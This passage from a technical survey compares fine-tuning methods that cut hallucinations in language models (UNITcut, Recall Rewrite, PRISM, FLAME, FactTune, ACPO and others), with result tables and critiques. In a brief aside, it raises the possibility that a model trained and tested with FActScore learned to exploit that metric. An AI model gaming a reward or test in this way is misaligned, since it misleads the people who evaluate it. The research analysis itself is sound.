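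The cause was in the training data, where GPT-5-mini had replaced the answers to prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. In 7 of the 302 refusals it had deleted no claims, and in 114 it had deleted at most a quarter of the factual claims. Code appeared in 31% of the refused examples and 14% of the others. Becker and colleagues suggest never letting the rewriter refuse when no claim has failed, which would fix the clearest cases but not most of the 114.

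### Where to set the threshold

Wu and colleagues chose the 75th percentile for simplicity and call it a heuristic. It gives a different cut-off in each dataset. In LIMA it corresponds to a CCP confidence (the product of a claim's word scores) of about 0.037, and in LFRQA to about 0.0025. A claim with a confidence of 0.01 would be removed from LIMA but kept in LFRQA. The very low values for ordinary human-written claims also show that CCP confidence is useful only for ranking claims.

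Recall Rewrite's thresholds have a more direct meaning, and Becker and colleagues tested five settings with the number of training refusals fixed at 100.

| A claim passes if | Factual claims kept | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 questions confirm it, contradictions ignored | 84.7% | 3,870 | 43.2% | 6,877 | 80.5% |
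| 1 question confirms it, at most 2 contradict it | 83.2% | 3,854 | 43.0% | 6,603 | 80.9% |
| 2 confirm it, at most 2 contradict it (default) | 79.4% | 2,989 | 43.9% | 6,006 | 82.8% |
| 2 confirm it, none contradicts it | 62.3% | 2,802 | 49.3% | 5,312 | 84.3% |
| 3 confirm it with both answers, at most 2 contradict it | 53.6% | 3,198 | 49.8% | 5,206 | 82.3% |

Stricter rules generally produce fewer supported claims but a higher share of them. The exception is the rule in the last row, which deletes almost half of the factual claims. It beats the default on both measures for biographies but does worse on both for WildHalu, so the best threshold depends on what users will ask. The looser settings are hard to recommend because UNITcut gives more supported claims and a higher share on both tests.

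### PRISM: making the model less sure of risky facts

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) leave the training text unchanged and modify the loss on words that state facts. Their data comes from real user requests answered by DeepSeek-V3. They extracted 3.3 million facts from 265,568 of these answers and gave each sentence a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1. If a sentence builds on an earlier one with a higher score, it gets that higher score. The scores measure how well supported the text is, not how familiar it is to the model.

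The model's confidence enters through an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t \alpha_t\big(-\log(1-p_t)\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the training answer, and $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of tokens that state facts. The factor $\alpha_t$ equals the risk where the penalty applies and 0 elsewhere. The ordinary loss pushes $p_t$ up and the penalty pushes it down. If both were averaged over the same number of tokens, a token with risk 0.5 would settle at $p_t = 1/(1+0.05)$, or about 0.95, for the recommended $\lambda = 0.1$. In practice the penalty is somewhat stronger, because it is averaged over fewer tokens. The model therefore still learns the risky fact, but with less than full confidence.

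The penalty applies only if the training token is the model's most likely token and would remain so after its probability was cut in proportion to the risk. Suppose the model gives "Petunia" a probability of 0.8 and the best alternative 0.1. With a risk of 0.5, Petunia would fall to 0.4 and the alternative would rise to 0.3, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.7, Petunia would fall to 0.24 and the alternative would rise to 0.38, so it doesn't. Xu and colleagues added this requirement so that training would not push the model toward a different text, but it also means that a fact with the maximum risk of 1 never receives the penalty.

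The gains were small. The table shows the average of three factual tests, in percent, for each base model.

| Base model | Ordinary SFT | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 74.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 73.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 67.2 | 72.9 |

PRISM also raised averages on general knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction-following by 0.7 to 3.9 points. But changing $\lambda$ on the 4B model moved the factual average between 73.7 and 74.5 with no clear trend, so the 4B model's half-point gain on that average may be noise. A version that masked doubtful facts without the penalty scored 73.8, no better than ordinary training.

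These tests are also a poor match for the problem because they mostly measure how well a model uses text it is given, while filters are meant to improve what it says from memory. One test scores whether an answer agrees with a given text, and the other two give the model five retrieved passages with each question. The same reservation applies to NOVA's four-point drop on Llama, for which Xu and colleagues also used different training data and a different quality model.

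### Errors avoided at equal coverage, and the cost

The third premise was that removing unfamiliar facts lowers errors with an acceptable loss of informativeness. UNITcut on Qwen 3 4B provides the best evidence for it. Compared with ordinary training, the model gave almost the same number of supported claims and refused no more often, but it made about a third fewer false claims on biographies and a quarter fewer on WildHalu. This gain in accuracy does not depend on how refusals are counted. But the result comes from one small model and one dataset, and the loss of informativeness in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that other models would not keep all of their coverage. Even with the filter, more than half of the Qwen model's claims about people were false.

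The premise holds for Recall Rewrite only if the user minds errors much more than omissions. On the biographies, it makes 7,000 fewer false claims than ordinary training but also 2,500 fewer true ones. On WildHalu, where the model knows more, it makes 1,300 fewer false claims and 1,900 fewer true ones. A user who considers a false claim as bad as a true one is good would prefer Recall Rewrite to ordinary training on the biographies. On WildHalu, the same user would prefer ordinary training to Recall Rewrite, and UNITcut to both.

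The filters are fairly cheap to run. Recall Rewrite used $44 of GPT-5-mini calls, or 1.3 cents per example, plus nearly 400,000 short answers from the base model. At that rate, the calls for a million examples would cost about $12,700. The questions account for $28 of the $44, and a trainer could reuse them for another base model because they do not depend on the model. Becker and colleagues still see the method more as a diagnostic tool than as a recipe for large datasets, partly because good questions are harder to write for complex answers. NOVA needs ten full answers for every example, about 520,000 for Alpaca, but then cuts training by 95%. UNITcut needs no sampled answers, only the model's word probabilities, a small inference model to compare alternatives, and GPT-4o to extract the claims and rewrite the answers.

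Filtering also prevents the model from learning the deleted facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* proposes self-distillation, which lets the model learn such facts while keeping most of what it knew before. Becker and colleagues did not include this method in their common test, so it is still unclear whether deleting true sentences is a better way than self-distillation to get the same reduction in errors.

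## Training on the model's own filtered answers

UNITcut and Recall Rewrite start from human answers and cut the claims that are unfamiliar to the model. A trainer can instead have the model write the training answers, remove the claims that look wrong, and fine-tune the model on the rest. This method rests on the assumption that a model writes only from what it has learned, so its own answers contain no unfamiliar facts.

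Becker and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in two ways. First, a model also invents details. If it makes up the nickname Clementine for Yo-Yo Ma's cello, that name is no more part of its knowledge than Petunia was. Second, some of what a model has learned is false. If it has learned that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute, it will write this every time, and training on its answers will reinforce the mistake. The model's own answers also leave out facts that it knows and that the human answer included.

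### FLAME

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on its own answers because of an experiment with biographies. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. Factual precision was 39.1% from memory and 55.4% with the documents. But fine-tuning on the biographies written with documents led to lower precision (35.7%) than fine-tuning on the ones written from memory (37.9%).

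The gap was much larger in preference training. Precision fell to 23.5% when the document-based biographies were the preferred answers and the ones from memory were the rejected answers. It rose to 41.6% when both answers in each pair came from memory and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred. Unfamiliar facts may not explain all of this difference, since the first set of pairs also trained the model against every answer it wrote from memory.

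Lin and colleagues then applied the idea to general prompts, using Llama 2 70B and 3,200 human-answered prompts from Open Assistant:

1. A model fine-tuned on the human answers sorts the prompts into those that need facts, such as a request for a short history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon.
2. For each factual prompt, the pretrained model sees five similar prompts with their human answers and then writes ten answers of its own. These replace the human answer. The other prompts keep theirs.
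3. The pretrained model is fine-tuned on the mixture.
4. The fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of 20,000 further prompts and scores them for how well they follow the instructions. The scores produce ordinary preference pairs for DPO.
5. For factual prompts, a separate checker also measures the share of each answer's claims that retrieved evidence supports. The answers with the highest and lowest shares form an extra pair, unless their instruction scores differ by more than half a point.

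The supervised stage doesn't filter the ten answers, and the preference stage relies on outside evidence rather than the model's confidence. Sorting the prompts helped. When Lin and colleagues instead mixed human and self-written answers for every prompt, precision on biographies after the supervised stage fell from 49.5% to 48.4%, and the model's win rate against one trained on human answers fell from 51.2% to 47.6%.

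In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the same 70B model in four versions. The table compares their results with the published ones. Win rates are from AlpacaEval, against the model in the second row.

| Training | Published: biography precision | Published: win rate | Retrained: biography precision | Retrained: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
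| Human answers | 44.7 | 27.1 | 53.9 | 26.1 |
| Human answers, then ordinary DPO | 42.3 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 50.0 |
| Own answers to factual prompts | 49.5 | 29.1 | 54.6 | 19.3 |
| Own answers, then DPO with factual pairs (FLAME) | 47.9 | 51.2 | 54.2 | 37.7 |

In the original experiment, fine-tuning on self-written answers cut false claims from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography and true ones only from 21.1 to 19.9. But the pretrained model had a precision of 53.1% when prompted with five example biographies. Self-written answers therefore reduced the accuracy lost in fine-tuning but did not make the model more accurate than before.

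In the retraining, the gain from self-written answers shrank from 4.8 points to 0.7, and the gain from the full method shrank from 5.6 to 2.6. Both shrank mainly because the models trained on human answers did much better than in the original. The retraining did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness, but Amatya and colleagues had to replace unreleased reward models and a retired judge, and they trained each version only once. They also applied FLAME to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no significant gain in precision over the released model. Becker and colleagues found no gain on Qwen 3 4B either.

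### Two sources of text and two filters

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tests the source of the training text separately from how it is filtered. The text came either from Wikipedia or from the model, which wrote ten answers about each subject. One filter kept the claims that MiniCheck, a small checking model, classified as supported by the subject's Wikipedia article, and the other kept those that a probe on the model's activations classified as true. Another model merged the remaining claims into prose, and a refusal replaced any answer with no claims left.

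The researchers did this for biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms, with Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct. The biographies covered 7,207 people for training, 250 others for the probe and 932 for testing.

The researchers controlled for length because the probe rejected more claims than the document check, and shorter answers tend to be more accurate. For each subject, they cut all four combinations of source and filter to the size of the one with the fewest claims, keeping the highest-scoring claims, or the first ones for unfiltered Wikipedia text. As a baseline, they randomly selected the same number of the model's own claims. The table gives the results for Mistral on biographies; the last two columns are rough figures calculated from the others.

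| Training text | Share of claims supported | Claims per answer | Refusals | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 19 | 44 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Wikipedia, probe filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Own answers, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Own answers, document check | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 7.8 | 3.4 |
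| Own answers, probe filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 8.0 | 2.5 |

The researchers call the last combination Epistemic Training. It had the highest precision for all three models in all three domains, although its lead over the document check was only 0.1 points for Llama on plots. On Mistral's biographies, the probe-filtered model made about as many true claims as the document-checked one and about a quarter fewer false ones, so it did not gain precision by leaving out true claims.

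Training on randomly chosen claims still produces half of the 47-point gain over the released model. That half may not come from brevity alone, because the number of random claims kept for each person depends on how many passed the real filters. The training answers are therefore shorter for people the model has learned little about. The model trained on these answers refused 28.5% of requests, almost as many as the others.

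The comparison between human and self-written text has a weakness too. The researchers had one Wikipedia text per subject but ten texts from the model, so they trained on the Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps. Earlier experiments had shown that the harm from unfamiliar facts grows as a model sees them repeatedly, so training on human text might have worked better with less repetition.

### Why a less accurate training set gave a more accurate model

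Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the biography claims that Mistral's probe kept, while the document check kept only supported claims. Even so, training on the probe-filtered text produced a more accurate model than training on the document-checked text.

One likely reason is that checking claims against documents doesn't remove lucky guesses. If one of the model's ten biographies happens to call the cello Petunia, the name matches Wikipedia and the claim stays in the training text, even though the model hasn't learned it. Training on the claim then teaches the model to guess nicknames, just as training on a human answer would. A probe is more likely to reject the claim, because the model's activations probably don't indicate that the model has learned it.

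The results for less famous people support this explanation. The researchers sorted the test subjects by how often their names occur in RedPajama, an open pretraining dataset they used as a stand-in for the models' own unpublished training data. On Mistral's biographies, the probe filter beat the document check by 19 points for the rarest quarter of names and by 6.5 points for the most common quarter. The size of these gaps is less reliable than the pattern, because the gaps average about 15 points across the four quarters, twice the gap in the main results. The pattern was less clear for plots and medical terms.

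The probe also tends to approve vaguer claims than the document check does. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, for example, only the probe approved the claim that he published books, while only the document check approved a claim giving the title of one. In Mistral's biographies, claims approved only by the probe averaged 5.8 words, against 7.0 for those approved only by the document check. Vague claims are more likely to be true, so a model that learns to write them will make fewer errors. MiniCheck sometimes rejects vague claims that are true, so the probe-filtered training text was probably more than 85.6% accurate. MiniCheck also scored the final answers, so this bias would not have favored the probe-filtered model.

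The TriviaQA results fit this account. TriviaQA answers are only a few words long, which leaves little room for vagueness. On this dataset, the probe did slightly worse than the document check (71.0% against 72.9% for Mistral, and 64.8% against 65.8% for Llama), though both differences are within the variation between runs.

### Shorter answers and more refusals

The probe-filtered Mistral made fewer than 6 true claims per requested biography, down from about 18, and fewer than 2 false claims, down from about 44. These averages include the biographies it refused to write. Part of the loss of claims comes from the length control, which cut every training answer to the shortest of four versions. A trainer who used only the probe could keep more claims, but the experiment does not show how accurate the resulting model would be.

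Two annotators rated how detailed 100 of this model's biographies were, ignoring accuracy. Of the 83 that were not refusals, both annotators found at least some useful detail in 71% but considered only 37% detailed. One answer consisted only of the sentence "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence."

The tradeoff was worse on TriviaQA. With the probe filter, Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 60% to 65%, but it refused to answer 61% of the questions. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 60% to about 25%.

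### Transfer to other subjects

Because the probe needs labeled claims, the researchers also tested whether training in one domain helps in another. The table shows Mistral's results after training on its own answers, filtered by the probe.

| Tested on | As released | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.6% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 56.8% |
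| Plots | 13.6% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 54.1% |
| Medical terms | 34.6% | 53.6% | 52.0% | 68.8% |

Training in another domain always helped Mistral, though less than training in the same domain. Llama improved in five of six cases, but its precision on plots fell by a point after training on medical terms. The probe filter beat the document check in 11 of the 12 transfers across both models, mostly by small margins.

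Much of the transfer between topics may come from the model learning to say less. After Mistral was trained on biographies, its answers about medical terms shrank from 66 claims to 24, and the number of true claims roughly halved. After training on plots, it refused to write 44.5% of the biographies. These tests had no random-filter baseline, so they do not show how much of the gain depended on choosing the right claims.

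Training on biographies also made answers about plots more accurate without shortening them. Mistral made about ten claims per plot before and after training, and the share of supported claims rose from 13.6% to 59.7%. The starting figure is strangely low compared with the released Llama's 47.4% on the same task.

### What the probe measures

The probe's training labels came from a document check, so it could have come to detect the kinds of claim Wikipedia usually supports, such as vague ones, regardless of what information the model has about the person. The paper instead describes the probe as detecting the model's internal beliefs. Testing a probe on another model's activations would help to settle this. If that probe worked equally well, the filter would not depend on information specific to this model.

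*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, and much less whether that is true. If so, a probe is well suited to removing the first kind of failure in self-written answers (Clementine) but poorly suited to removing the second (the flute).

Probes can also fail outright. Llama's probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, so the researchers could not train that version at all.

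### Newer models

All three models in the experiment date from 2023 and 2024, have seven to nine billion parameters and had already been trained as assistants. The probe filter does not seem to have been tested on a newer model yet. The closest test is Becker and colleagues' Evidence Rewrite on Qwen 3 4B, which uses a document check instead of a probe. It reduced false claims, but on biographies it also lost many true ones.

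Evidence Rewrite also needed an extra step in which the base model expanded its short first answer before the check. Without this step, the model gave a third fewer supported claims on the biographies, and the share of its claims that were supported fell from 42.3% to 37.8%, barely above ordinary training. Since UNITcut started from human answers and still did better than Evidence Rewrite, the advantage of self-written text may not carry over to newer models or to more varied prompts.

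### Entrenched errors and gaps

False claims that pass the filter may become harder to remove. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested this with six Qwen and OLMo models in reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a correct answer also earned a reward for any false statements in the reasoning before it. They turned each false statement $h$ into a multiple-choice question and measured how much more often later versions of the model chose it:

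$$m(h)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}a(M_j,h)-a(M_t,h)$$

Here $M_t$ is the last version of the model saved before the training step that rewarded $h$, $M_T$ is the final version, and $a$ is 1 if the model chooses $h$ and 0 otherwise. The average rise was 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions outside the training data. When "None of the above" was an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward. They also learned false statements almost as strongly when they had retracted them in the same reasoning as when they had not.

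Supervised fine-tuning on self-written text also raises the probability of any false claims in it, so a similar effect is plausible. The rise was fairly small, and the tests measured which option a model picks, not what it writes unprompted. Still, the results are a reason to filter every claim in a self-written answer, including claims in any reasoning before it.

Self-training can also entrench gaps in a model's knowledge, because a model cannot learn a fact from answers that never mention it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* raises the concern that a model may know less about people of some genders or races and learn to refuse requests about them more often. Precision would not reveal this, because it excludes refusals.

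## Ranking long answers by confidence and training on the ranking

A trainer can rank the model's whole answers instead of cutting doubtful claims out of them. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a score ranks them, and DPO makes the higher-ranked answers more likely. If the score comes from the model's own confidence, the trainer needs no reference documents. Tian and colleagues built the first full method of this kind, FactTune-MC.

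### FactTune-MC step by step

1. The model writes ten short biographies of each person in the training set, or six answers to each medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims.
3. Each claim gets a score by sampling agreement: the pretrained Llama 1 7B answers a question about the claim 20 times, and the share of answers in the largest group is the score. Two answers count as the same if they contain the same words, ignoring words such as "the".
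4. The average of the claim scores becomes the score of the whole answer.
5. Every two answers to a prompt form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as better. Ties form no pair.
6. Tian and colleagues fine-tune the model on all the sampled answers, then train it on the pairs with DPO.

Ten biographies per person give 45 pairs, and six answers per medical question give 15, so 288 people and 900 questions produce about 13,000 pairs for each task.

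A second version, FactTune-FS, replaces step 3 with a check of each claim against a Wikipedia article, so unlike FactTune-MC it relies on outside evidence. A claim scores 1 if the article supports it and 0 if not, so the answer's score is its factual precision.

Suppose the model has written two biographies of Mary Wollstonecraft, and that repeated questions give these invented results:

| Biography | Claim | Largest group among 20 answers | Score |
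|---|---|---|---|
| A | She wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* | 20 | 1.00 |
| A | She was born in London | 16 | 0.80 |
| A | She worked as a lady's companion in York | 6 ("Bath") | 0.30 |
| B | She wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* | 20 | 1.00 |
| B | She was the mother of Mary Shelley | 19 | 0.95 |
| B | She married William Godwin | 17 | 0.85 |

Biography A averages 0.70 and B averages 0.93, so B becomes the preferred answer in the pair. Wollstonecraft worked in Bath, not York, but the correct city would also have scored 0.30. The ranking therefore favors biographies that mention her husband and daughter over ones that mention her early job, even when the job's city is correct.

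### Choosing which claims to make

This explains how a confidence reward can improve accuracy without outside evidence. A request for a biography leaves open which facts the model includes. Tian and colleagues treat a long answer as a series of questions that test the model's knowledge, and they want training to favor the questions the model is likely to answer correctly.

In their example, a calibrated model gives 1955 a probability of 0.7 as Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth and 1953 a probability of 0.3. It writes 1955 in 70% of its biographies, and a calibrated model is right about such an answer 70% of the time. The same reasoning applies to 1953, so the chance that a biography gives the right year is

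$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

When the model spreads its probability evenly over ten answers to a question, its claim has an expected accuracy of only 0.10. If the model writes about the birth year instead, the expected accuracy rises to 0.58, although the model has learned nothing new. The method only requires the model to be more confident on subjects where it is more often right.

Tian and colleagues also used this sum as the claim's score in a variant called FactTune-EC, with similar results. Another variant used less compute by skipping the questions and having the model fill in the names in its own text again. On Llama 1's biographies, this variant's precision was 74.2%, compared with 81.9% for the full method.

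This benefit applies only to long answers, because a short question such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" gives the model no choice of what to write about.

### Which version cut errors by 58%

The first version of the paper, from 2023, announces a 58% lower error rate on biographies and a 40% lower one on medical questions, compared with Llama 2 7B Chat. Both figures belong to FactTune-FS, the version that uses Wikipedia. The paper's tables give these reductions:

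| Method | Biographies, 2023 version | Medical questions, 2023 version | Biographies, 2024 version | Medical questions, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune-FS | 58% | 40% | 47% | 50% |
| FactTune-MC | 39% | 19% | 4% | 23% |

The 2024 version has a test set of 125 people instead of 59. Its abstract gives 53% for biographies, but this seems to be the share of the error rate that remained, since the table implies a 47% reduction. FactTune-MC's advantage over the chat model on biographies almost disappears with the larger test set.

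However, the chat model is a poor baseline for judging the ranking because it had much other training. It is fairer to compare with the same model after ordinary SFT. The next table gives average claims per answer from the 2024 version.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
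| Llama 1, FactTune-MC | 9.7 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama 1, FactTune-FS | 14.5 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 2, SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2, FactTune-MC | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2, FactTune-FS | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat, as released | 21.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat, FactTune-MC | 19.1 | 5.0 | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, FactTune-FS | 20.0 | 4.4 | 11.9 | 6.2 |

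On biographies, FactTune-MC reduced the number of errors by 63% for Llama 1 and 46% for Llama 2, but it also reduced the number of correct claims by 28% and 13%. On medical questions, both models made more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones. These results are good evidence that ranking by confidence can make long answers more accurate. The benefit was smaller for the chat model, which made 21% fewer errors on biographies but 8% more on medical questions.

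FactTune-FS did better in almost every comparison. This version was both trained and tested with FActScore, so the model might have learned to exploit it. But human checkers who read 25 biographies from each model also found a large gain, from 58.2% precision for Llama 1 after SFT to 84.6% after FactTune-FS. Humans did not check FactTune-MC in this way, but it had less opportunity to exploit FActScore because its training never used it.

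Llama 1 still made confident mistakes after fine-tuning with FactTune-MC. Its sample biography of Greta Gerwig dates her film *Lady Bird* to 2012, five years too early, and credits her with the title role in a film about Jackie Kennedy.

### Why averages favor short and vague answers

If an answer has $n$ claims with an average score of $\bar{s}$, adding a claim with score $s$ changes the average to

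$$\bar{s}' = \frac{n\bar{s} + s}{n+1}$$

This is higher than before only if $s > \bar{s}$. In biography B, the marriage to Godwin scores 0.85, so leaving it out would raise the average from 0.93 to 0.975, even though most readers would want a fact that is 85% likely to be true.

Vagueness raises the score for the same reason. If the 20 answers split between 1757, 1759 and 1761 as Wollstonecraft's year of birth, the year gets a low score, while "she was born in the eighteenth century" gets a perfect one.

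FactTune-FS also averages over claims, but Llama 2 made more claims after it than after SFT. One likely reason is that a true detail scores 1 on the Wikipedia check however unsure the model is, so adding it does not lower the average. When confidence is the score, a true detail that the model recalls only sometimes can lower the average. DPO also makes very short answers less likely, because it learns from a fixed set of sampled answers, few of which are a single sentence.

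Reinforcement learning can change a model's answers much more, since the model keeps writing new ones and can discover shorter ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Qwen2.5 14B. They trained a small scoring model on claims written by the pretrained Qwen and checked against Wikipedia. During reinforcement learning, the scorer rates each claim from 0 to 1 without further look-ups, and the average rating is the reward.

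To counter the tendency toward short answers, they added a checklist. Before training, the pretrained model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the important claims that Wikipedia supports form the checklist. The model earns a further reward for the share of the checklist that its answer covers, and for not contradicting the items it mentions. The table shows results for each reward alone and for the best combination. LongWiki, LongFact and Factory are benchmarks of long factual answers. Recall on LongWiki counts supported claims up to a target of 32, and the win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the pretrained model's.

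| Reward | Biography precision | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – | – |
| Average claim score only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |

The averaged reward alone gave the highest precision, but it nearly halved recall and produced answers that the judge mostly rated unfavorably. Adding the checklist lowered biography precision by eight points but brought recall back to slightly above its starting level. All the trained versions also had a penalty for excessive length, which may have worsened the drop in recall, but the checklist offset the drop.

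The checklist contains only facts the model can already produce, so this method, like FactTune-MC, changes which facts the model states without teaching it new ones. Unlike FactTune-MC, it needs Wikipedia to prepare the checklist and the scorer.

Li and colleagues also tried Intuitor, a method that uses the model's own certainty as the reward, on a supervised fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 14B. Biography precision rose from 48.7% to 52.7% and LongWiki recall stayed at about 50%, but the judge preferred the new answers in only about 42% of comparisons on both LongFact and Factory.

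### Adding up agreement instead of averaging it

Replacing the average with a sum also avoids the problem. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) sample 30 answers to a prompt from the model and treat each sentence as one fact. A small embedding model groups sentences with similar meanings across all the answers. A sentence adds 1 to its answer's score if its group contains at least two sentences, and subtracts 1 if it is alone. The answers with the highest and lowest totals form one preference pair for DPO.

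ACPO takes much less computation than FactTune-MC because it needs no separate questions. Chen and colleagues estimate that FactTune would have needed two million GPT-3.5 calls for their 2,097 training prompts. ACPO scores the answers to a prompt in 3.3 seconds.

They compared it with FactAlign, which learns from claims checked against Wikipedia. The table gives biography results. The last two columns are rough figures calculated from the others.

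| Model | Precision | Claims | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, as released | 55.9% | 61.0 | 34 | 27 |
| Llama 3 8B, FactAlign | 57.1% | 56.7 | 32 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B, ACPO | 58.0% | 68.0 | 39 | 29 |
| Phi-3 mini, as released | 41.7% | 88.4 | 37 | 52 |
| Phi-3 mini, FactAlign | 47.1% | 100.9 | 48 | 53 |
| Phi-3 mini, ACPO | 51.8% | 67.1 | 35 | 32 |

ACPO has the highest precision for both models, but it reduced the number of errors only for Phi-3. Phi-3 made 37% fewer errors and lost few correct claims, while Llama 3 made more correct claims but also slightly more errors.

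The sum explains the difference in length. Phi-3 had three inconsistent groups of sentences for every consistent one, so an extra sentence usually lowered the total and shorter answers tended to rank higher. Llama 3's ratio was 1.8 to 1, and its preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether brevity alone could explain the gain. When they trained Phi-3 to prefer the shortest answer, it made only 10.6 claims per biography, with a precision of 42.8%, barely above the released model. Training it to prefer the longest answer gave a precision of 41.3%. Agreement between answers must therefore provide information about truth that length does not. The penalty also mattered, since precision was 46.9% without it.

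More training on agreement did not keep improving accuracy. A second round raised the consistency score of Phi-3's biographies from 1.27 to 2.30 but lowered their precision from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model overfit to the training prompts.

### Training the model to judge its own claims

Sampling agreement measures what the model tends to write, but a model can sometimes recognize that a claim it has just written is false. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2024) therefore has the model judge each claim and uses P(True) as the score. As in FactTune-MC, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and writes the questions, and each answer's average claim score determines its rank for DPO.

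They found the untrained model overconfident in its judgements, so they first trained it to judge. The model answered about 82,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia and BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks. A small language-inference model compared each answer $a$ with the reference. For a correct answer, "True" became the better verdict $r_+$ and "False" the worse one $r_-$, and the reverse for an incorrect answer. The loss raises the probability of the right verdict:

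$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(r_+\mid q,a)-\log\pi(r_-\mid q,a)\big)\big]$$

If the model gave the same answer several times, all the copies stayed in the training data. A frequent answer that is usually right therefore counts for more, which helps calibration.

This training raised the AUROC of Llama 2 7B's judgements by four to eight points on five multiple-choice benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA it rose from 0.80 to 0.85, but on TruthfulQA only from 0.51 to 0.59. Biographies improved as well:

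| Model | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 7.7 | 16.9 | 30.7% |
| with FactTune-MC | 11.0 | 21.3 | 30.9% |
| with untrained P(True) | 6.2 | 13.2 | 31.3% |
| with trained P(True) | 8.5 | 13.5 | 38.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5% |
| with FactTune-MC | 12.6 | 16.2 | 42.7% |
| with untrained P(True) | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7% |
| with trained P(True) | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5% |

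Most of the gain in precision came from training the judge. With the untrained judge, precision rose by only 0.6 points for Llama 1 and 2.2 for Llama 2. With the trained judge, Llama 1 made fewer errors than at the start, but Llama 2 made 14% more errors and 37% more correct claims.

FactTune-MC did much worse here than in the original paper and added errors to both models' answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they used too few training prompts for it. They also used a different baseline, the pretrained model prompted with examples rather than a model after SFT.

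The judge is trained on reference answers, so the method uses outside evidence, although not about the people in the biographies. The version without judge training also did poorly on a newer model, Qwen2.5 14B. Li and colleagues found that biography precision rose from 46.8% to 52.0%, but recall on LongFact fell from 61% to 23%, and the judge rated the resulting model's answers above the pretrained model's in only 9% of comparisons.

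Two 2026 papers use related signals. *Think Through Uncertainty* trains a model to assign a confidence to each claim in a long answer, so it can leave out the uncertain ones. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* computes the reward from the model's internal states, in a system that also retrieves documents.

### Scorers that err on the low side

A learned scorer can be wrong about unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues showed this with models trained to predict whether an answer to a quiz question is correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training set were correct answers, the scorer gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether they were right or wrong. When those examples were all incorrect, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

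Kang and colleagues argue that a scorer's overestimates do more harm than its underestimates. If the scorer approves an invented detail, training encourages the model to make up more like it. If it wrongly rejects a true detail, the model only learns to leave that detail out. Reinforcement learning makes overestimates more harmful because it moves the model toward whatever the scorer rates too highly.

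They therefore built a "conservative" scorer in four steps:

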